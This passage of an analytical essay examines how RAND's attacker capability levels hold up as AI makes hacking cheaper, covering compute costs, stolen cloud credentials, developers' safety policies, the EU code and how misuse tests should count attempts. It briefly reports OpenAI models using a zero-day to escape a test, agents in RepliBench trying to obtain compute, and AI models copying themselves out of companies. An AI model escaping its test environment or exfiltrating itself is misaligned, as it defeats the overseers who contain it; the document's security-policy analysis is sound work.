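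The costs should also fall. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of two to three each year. At that rate, the $900,000 system would cost between $100,000 and $225,000 after two years, and would fit an OC2 budget after roughly four to six and a half years. Better software could speed this up. In *Incalmo*, Singer and colleagues found that small models with software designed for network attacks outperformed larger models without it.

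Somala and Emberson of Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card can run models about as good as the leading ones of 6 to 12 months earlier. A lone professional can therefore afford to run a fairly capable model. But one card is slow and would not replace dozens of copies of the model running at once.

Keeping access to the hardware can be harder than paying for it. A cloud company can close an account when it notices suspicious use, and a provider of a closed model can cut off a customer immediately. Long contracts for large numbers of chips usually require a registered business and credit checks. *RepliBench* (Black et al., 2025) tested whether AI agents could obtain computing power by themselves. The agents could operate cloud services but failed the identity checks, so a person would have had to help. Some smaller marketplaces accept cryptocurrency and check customers less, but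 they have far fewer chips to rent.

The model also has to communicate with the network it is attacking. Large open-weight models take up hundreds of gigabytes, while the main file of WannaCry, malware that spread worldwide in 2017, takes up less than four megabytes. An attacker would therefore normally keep the model elsewhere and control a small program inside the victim's network. Defenders can look for the traffic between the two, and an isolated network blocks it altogether, however much computing power the attacker has.

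### When someone else pays

An attacker may use much more computing power than they pay for. Brucato's *LLMjacking* describes how criminals used stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at the account holder's expense. If an attacker spends $600 on an operation and runs $50,000 worth of tokens on a stolen account, the operation is at OC1 by spending and OC3 by the value of the resources used.

The $50,000 is the right figure to compare with a reference team, because it reflects how much work the model did. But the $600 is a better guide to who could afford to do the same, provided they could also steal an account. Stolen accounts are probably better suited to short operations than long ones, since a sudden rise in use may alert the provider or the owner.

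Attackers can also fund an operation with money they steal during it, so their starting budget is a poor limit on what they can do. North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Elliptic, a company that traces such payments. That is at least 2.5 times the defector's estimate of what the country spends on hacking each year.

### Two readings of a level

RAND grades an operation by comparing it with a reference team's work, so one person with an AI model could in principle run an OC3-grade operation on an OC1 budget. An OC2 budget is more realistic for now, because the full cost of a successful attack in the earlier worked example was about $2,600. The comparison works only up to OC3, because a lone AI user doesn't have the powers of a state.

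How this affects the scale is unclear, because the definitions do not specify which tools the reference team has. In 2024, a team of ten experienced professionals had no AI model that could take over a company network by itself, but today each member could direct several.

If the reference team keeps the tools of 2024, each level stands for a fixed capability, which gets cheaper as AI improves, and the lone AI user has reached OC3. If the team instead gets new tools as they appear, each level stands for fixed resources, and what a team can do with those resources grows. The lone AI user then stays at OC1 or OC2, because ten professionals with the same AI would still do much better.

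The definitions support both readings. "Comparable to" suggests that a level is a fixed capability, while the exact headcounts and budgets suggest that it is a fixed set of resources. OC5 is a special case because its team has expertise years ahead of public knowledge, so its standard rises as that knowledge advances.

The choice affects which attackers a defender should expect. The imaginary dental software company decided to stop amateurs and most lone professionals, which corresponds to SL2. Suppose that in 2024 it faced 100 operations a year by amateurs, 10 by lone professionals and one by a gang. AI then enables the amateurs behind 20 of their 100 operations to do what the gang could do in 2024, and nothing else changes.

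| | 2024 | Now, with fixed resources | Now, with fixed capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 operations | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| OC2 operations | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| OC3 operations | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Defences needed at each level | The 2024 lists | Stronger than the 2024 lists | The 2024 lists |

On the first reading, the managers should expect no more OC3 operations than before, but they need stronger defences against OC1. On the second, they should expect 21 times as many OC3 operations and move up to SL3. Both readings lead to a similar result if the managers follow them consistently, because the company has to stop the same 21 capable attackers.

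Mixing the readings can lead managers to underestimate their risk. If they count attackers by their resources but keep the 2024 list of SL2 defences, they will think that only one operation a year can threaten them. If a gang-grade operation succeeds 40% of the time against those defences, they will expect 0.4 breaches a year but suffer 8.4. This mistake is easy to make because the number of attackers and the list of defences often come from different documents.

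Public statistics would not necessarily reveal the mistake. ITPro reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 incidents as nationally significant. That label describes the consequences for the country, so we can't tell from the total whether gangs became more active or amateurs became more capable. The NCSC did conclude that AI makes attacks easier, faster and cheaper, which is consistent with the same capability costing less over time.

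Defining a level by a fixed capability is probably more useful for choosing defences, because engineers design a defence to stop particular methods, whoever uses them. Defining it by fixed resources is more useful for forecasting the number of attackers, because it is easier to estimate how many people have $1,000 and a free week than how many can match a 2024 gang.

### How far RAND's own cautions help

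RAND anticipated some of these problems. It described the levels as thresholds along a continuum, told readers to adapt them to their own situation, and said that its scores applied to the time of writing.

The continuum helps with cases near a boundary. An operation that costs $1.1 million is not very different from one that costs $900,000, so no one needs to argue about whether it belongs at OC3 or OC4. The continuum doesn't help with an attacker who has plenty of computing power but no access, because that attacker is high on one attribute and low on another rather than between two levels.

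Adapting the levels works better, because Nevo and colleagues published a separate score for each of their 38 methods. An analyst can use these to build a new column for an attacker who does not fit any level. Suppose AI raises a lone amateur to OC3 in the five categories that cover software, passwords, access controls and AI systems. The amateur then gets OC3 scores for the 20 methods in those categories and keeps the OC1 scores for the other 18, which involve physical access, suppliers, surveillance and human spies.

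| Attacker | Methods scoring above 1 | Methods scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 0 |
| OC2 | 15 | 2 |
| Amateur with AI | 19 | 8 |
| OC3 | 29 | 13 |

On these assumptions, the amateur with AI is between OC2 and OC3. If AI also helped as much with attacks through suppliers, the two counts would rise to 22 and 10. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because some of the OC3 scores may reflect what insiders can do, but the full column is still more useful to a defender than either label because it shows which methods to worry about. Adapting the levels therefore largely solves the problem of missing access. However, two analysts who adapt them differently will no longer mean the same thing by OC3, a confusion the levels were partly meant to prevent.

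The scores are dated because the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially, as Nevo and colleagues wrote. They marked seven methods whose nature they thought could change very rapidly. Five involve AI systems, and the other two are deceiving employees and guessing passwords. One of the most important changes came in a method they did not mark, finding and using a zero-day, which OpenAI's models did to escape from their test in July 2026.

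Dating the scores also implies that a level stands for fixed resources rather than fixed capabilities, because otherwise the chance of success at OC1 could not change over time. That reading fits RAND's expectation that its lists of defences would need corrections, since SL1 has to become stronger as amateurs do. But the scores and lists then need regular updates. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not update the 2024 scores for stealing model weights, because they asked their experts about research know-how instead. A company that still uses those scores is in effect treating the levels as fixed capabilities.

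Levels would be clearer if everyone who used one gave a year for the reference team's tools. "Comparable to ten professionals with the tools of 2024" is clumsier than "OC3", but two readers would understand it the same way. Anyone using a level would still have to describe the attacker's access separately, because neither a newer model nor a larger budget puts someone inside the building.

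## How developers, regulators and testers use the levels

An AI developer may promise to keep out "well-resourced" attackers, or to hold back a model that would help "low-skilled" ones. What the promise covers depends on whom the developer counts as well-resourced or low-skilled, and few developers specify this.

### The attackers in twelve policies

Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in the safety policies that twelve developers had published by 21 April 2026. The survey covered hacking and weapons of mass destruction. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either. The table shows some of the more informative policies.

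| Developer and date of policy | Attackers who want weapons | Attackers who hack |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Someone moderately skilled, for example with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | From a person with a science education to an expert with a PhD | From "low-skilled" to "well-resourced and expert" |
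| OpenAI, April 2025 | From novices with a basic technical background to experts | "Unilateral actors" and professional hackers |
| Meta, April 2026 | From small cells with low or moderate skill to a group with extensive resources | No direct description, only a comparison with expert teams working for a month or more |
| Magic, July 2024 | An expert or a non-expert | A talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing power |

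Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, gave by far the most precise description of an attacker. The attacker is a student who doesn't fit any of RAND's levels, because their skill suggests OC1 but their time and money match an OC3 team. That combination is more worrying now than in 2024, because $1 million buys about 435 billion tokens from a much better model, compared with at least 200 billion at RAND's 2024 price.

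Several companies also promise realistic tests. Microsoft aims to account for the resources attackers would have, and OpenAI aims to approximate the most effort attackers are likely to make. Zhang points out that nobody can check such a promise without knowing who the attacker is. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no descriptions of attackers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommends stating the tools, skills and resources that an attack would require in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum found that its members' policies on hacking concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out the strongest ones, who may be capable of the greatest harm. Its members also had not agreed on what "significant" uplift means.

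Meta partly avoids the question by describing the target. The Forum reported that one of Meta's thresholds is the fully automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. If the model does everything itself, the attacker's skill hardly matters, but a tester still has to decide how much the attacker can spend and how often the model may try.

### Google DeepMind's use of OC3

Zhang quotes an argument about OC3 from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The company expected groups with low to medium resources to gain most from a model that helps with weapons, presumably because states already employ experts. These groups might try to steal such a model to use it without its safeguards, but Google DeepMind thought they probably posed a less serious threat of theft than an OC3 group. If that is right, security that stops weaker attackers removes most of this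 risk, and stopping OC3 attackers as well would add little.

The argument assumes that whoever steals the model will also use it. A criminal gang with no interest in weapons could steal the model and sell it, or publish it for anyone to download. A group that wants a weapon would then need no hacking skill to get the model.

The argument also treats OC3 as a set of resources that such groups lack. This was more reasonable in September 2025 than it is now, because a small group with one of the latest AI models might run an OC3-grade operation without ten professionals or $1 million. The argument never covered rich groups like Aum Shinrikyo.

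Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) recommends a security level for models that reach a dangerous capability, but the company can accept a lower level that it judges adequate. One possible reason for accepting a lower level is that it matches the security other developers give similar models. This is a weak test, because developers could all match one another and still all be vulnerable to OC3 attackers. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes a new and stricter "Security Level 2+" but criticises the framework's reliance on the company's own judgement.

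### An OC3 team in the European code

The European Union has come closest to writing an attacker level into a public rule. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must set a "Security Goal" that specifies the threat actors their defences should stop. These must include non-state attackers from outside, insiders, and any others the developer expects given its models' capabilities.

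The code's glossary, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints, defines the non-state attackers as those whose operations are comparable to the work of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. They have major attack infrastructure but no access to the target. The definition does not mention RAND's OC3, but it describes the same team, with the budget in euros instead of dollars.

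The Commission defined insiders separately, which avoids the confusion RAND created by putting them in the same level as gangs. Its definition includes AI models that copy themselves out of the company. The code lets each developer decide whether its goal should cover attacks by states.

The code's security measures mention RAND's 2024 report only as an example of guidance that developers can compare their defences with, and do not set a RAND security level. An earlier draft may have been more specific, since METR's sample company policy, *Safety Security Framework*, apparently written for that draft, requires at least SL3. METR's later version, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), is based on the final code and describes individual protections such as encrypting the weights and limiting who can access them.

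Signatories can replace the listed defences with others that achieve the same objectives, but each must explain to the EU's AI Office how its defences meet the goal. The security requirements don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would have no reason to steal it.

### Anthropic's recommendation of SL4

Anthropic issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between February and July 2026, and Zhang quotes version 3.1, which is three versions old. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, explains "well-resourced team" with the example of a programme that has millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top universities. Its budget matches that of an OC4 attacker, but it has none of OC4's state powers.

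Anthropic asks whether such a team could use a model to develop a new chemical or biological weapon without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists. It compares the result with what the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date keeps the measured uplift from shrinking each time attackers get better models elsewhere.

Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace these specialists and for models that could automate the work of large research teams. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following them on its own. For the weapons risk, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, a standard on its own scale. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers that this standard's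 security measures had to stop.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic no longer promises to pause development if it cannot put the necessary protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some commitments, including those on RAND's security levels, make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind less careful competitors. This may be a good reason not to act alone, though the model would still be as easy to steal.

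Anthropic's recommended security level also depends on which attackers belong to a credible international safety regime. If a powerful state joined, its intelligence agencies would no longer count as a threat to the weights, so the necessary level could fall even though no attacker had become weaker.

### From an attacker to a test

Testers have to translate the assumed attacker into test settings. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example by giving it better tools, more tokens or fine-tuning (extra training on chosen material). Under the European code, testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests and requires an "adequate" computing budget, but doesn't specify an amount. It describes the people who might steal a model much more precisely than those who might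 misuse it.

The next table shows one way to translate two of RAND's levels, assuming the attacker spends the whole budget on tokens at $2.30 per million and uses 50 million tokens per attempt.

| Test setting | OC2: one professional | OC3: ten professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | About 4.3 billion | About 435 billion |
| Number of attempts | About 87 | About 8,700 |
| Time | Several weeks | Several months, over many sessions |
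| Tools | Public tools and personal infrastructure | Custom software and major infrastructure |
| Fine-tuning | Little or none | Substantial retraining of an open-weight model |
| Human participants | One security professional | A team of ten with separate roles |

Few testers can run an experiment for months or make 8,700 attempts, so most have to extrapolate from smaller tests. Google DeepMind acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do, and concludes that its tests should be cautious. It also aims to use "appropriate" amounts of computing power, but again gives no figure.

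Zhang suggests several ways to make tests better reflect a particular attacker. Testers should supply any steps the attacker already knows how to do, because otherwise the test may record a failure at a step the attacker could have done without help. Participants also need time to learn an unfamiliar system. A two-hour session that includes an hour of learning may seriously underestimate what someone could do in several weeks.

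Developers may need to test different models differently against the same attacker. An OC3 team can retrain an open-weight model as soon as it comes out, but has to steal a closed one first. The developer of a closed model might therefore leave extensive fine-tuning out of its misuse tests if it has good evidence that its security stops OC3 attackers. If the security is weaker than claimed, those tests will have been too easy because they omitted fine-tuning that attackers could do.

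### Five attempts or a hundred

The number of attempts alone can decide the result. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that gives the assumed attacker a better than 50% chance of breaking into a certain network. One model succeeds in 10% of attempts, and each attempt costs $168, as in AISI's hardest test. The table assumes that the attempts are independent.

| Attempts | Cost | Chance of at least one success | Extra safeguards required? |
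|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $168 | 10% | No |
| 5 | $840 | 41% | No |
| 7 | $1,176 | 52% | Yes |
| 59 | $9,912 | 99.8% | Yes |
| 100 | $16,800 | 99.997% | Yes |

An amateur with $1,000 can afford five attempts, and a lone professional with $10,000 can afford 59. The developer can therefore release the model without extra safeguards if its policy is about amateurs, but not if it is about professionals. Testers use pass@5 and pass@100 to mean the chance of at least one success in five or 100 attempts, and Zhang asks which better reflects an attacker's time and money. A policy that mentions only a "low-skilled actor" is not specific enough to choose between them.

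Ruling out a danger also takes many more attempts than the attacker would make. A model with a 10% success rate has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row, so five failures are weak evidence that a model is safe. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has a less than even chance of succeeding even once, the tester would need about 430 attempts without a success. At $168 per attempt, that would cost about $73,000. Zhang suggests that developers worried about attackers with large budgets should spend correspondingly more on testing.

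A hundred attempts are most useful to an attacker who can tell which one worked. Hackers usually can, because they either get into the network or don't. Someone with a hundred answers to a question about a laboratory procedure may be unable to pick out the right one without doing the experiment. Pass@100 could therefore greatly exaggerate the danger in biology, but it is a reasonable measure for many hacking tasks unless early failures alert the defender.

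### The attacker OpenAI assumed

OpenAI had to make such choices before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model by modifying it. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of "7 figures USD" ($1 million to $10 million), but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

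This attacker has an OC4 budget. Wallace and colleagues did not specify a number of people, so the team may be much smaller than OC4 describes. Even after their modifications, gpt-oss performed worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in biology and hacking. They concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from open-weight models, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

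The large budget makes this result more reassuring than the same result from a test with an amateur's $1,000 would have been. But OpenAI can't withdraw the model, and modifying it will get cheaper over time. If costs fall as fast as Epoch AI estimates, modifications that cost $5 million in 2025 will cost about $560,000 to $1.25 million in 2027. Attackers may also find better methods than the ones OpenAI used.

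Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss, modified as a millionaire could modify it, with competing open-weight models as released. They recognised that this underestimates the worst the competitors could do. The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the risk.

### Should everyone plan for the same attacker?

Zhang proposes that every developer describe its attackers with the same six attributes and explain in the report on each new model how the tests reflected them. An independent body would check that the tests matched the descriptions and record both in a public register, ideally before the results were known. That would make it harder for a developer to choose a weak attacker after seeing that its model was dangerous.

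Zhang argues that developers can share a vocabulary even though organisations face different threats and may disagree about which attackers to fear, and that sharing one would make their disagreements visible. For example, Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced attackers using AI to expand their operations, whereas most company policies concentrate on novices. Readers can compare these views only if both sides describe their attackers clearly.

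This is a good answer for vocabulary, but it leaves open whether developers should also test against the same attacker. For theft, they probably shouldn't all have to. A state may work very hard to steal the world's best model and ignore a mediocre one, and a company in one country may face spies who have little interest in a company elsewhere.

The objection is much weaker for misuse. Someone who wants help with an attack can choose among all the available models, so developers face largely the same population of attackers. If one developer tests against a novice with five attempts and another against a professional with a hundred, the attacker can go to the first developer, whose test was easier. A common minimum attacker level for misuse tests would prevent this, and developers with special concerns could still test against stronger attackers.

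A common minimum would need frequent updates. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency changes only in rare cases. But the cost of an AI-run attack can fall sharply within months, as it did in AISI's tests, so a minimum set as a fixed number of attempts or dollars could be badly out of date long before the next review.

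Developers could keep their results useful for longer by publishing them for several kinds of attacker. In the example above, one extra table could give the model's chance of success with 5, 59 and 100 attempts, and the number of tokens per attempt. A bank worried about amateurs and a government worried about foreign agencies could each look up the row that applied to them, and recalculate the cost when prices changed.
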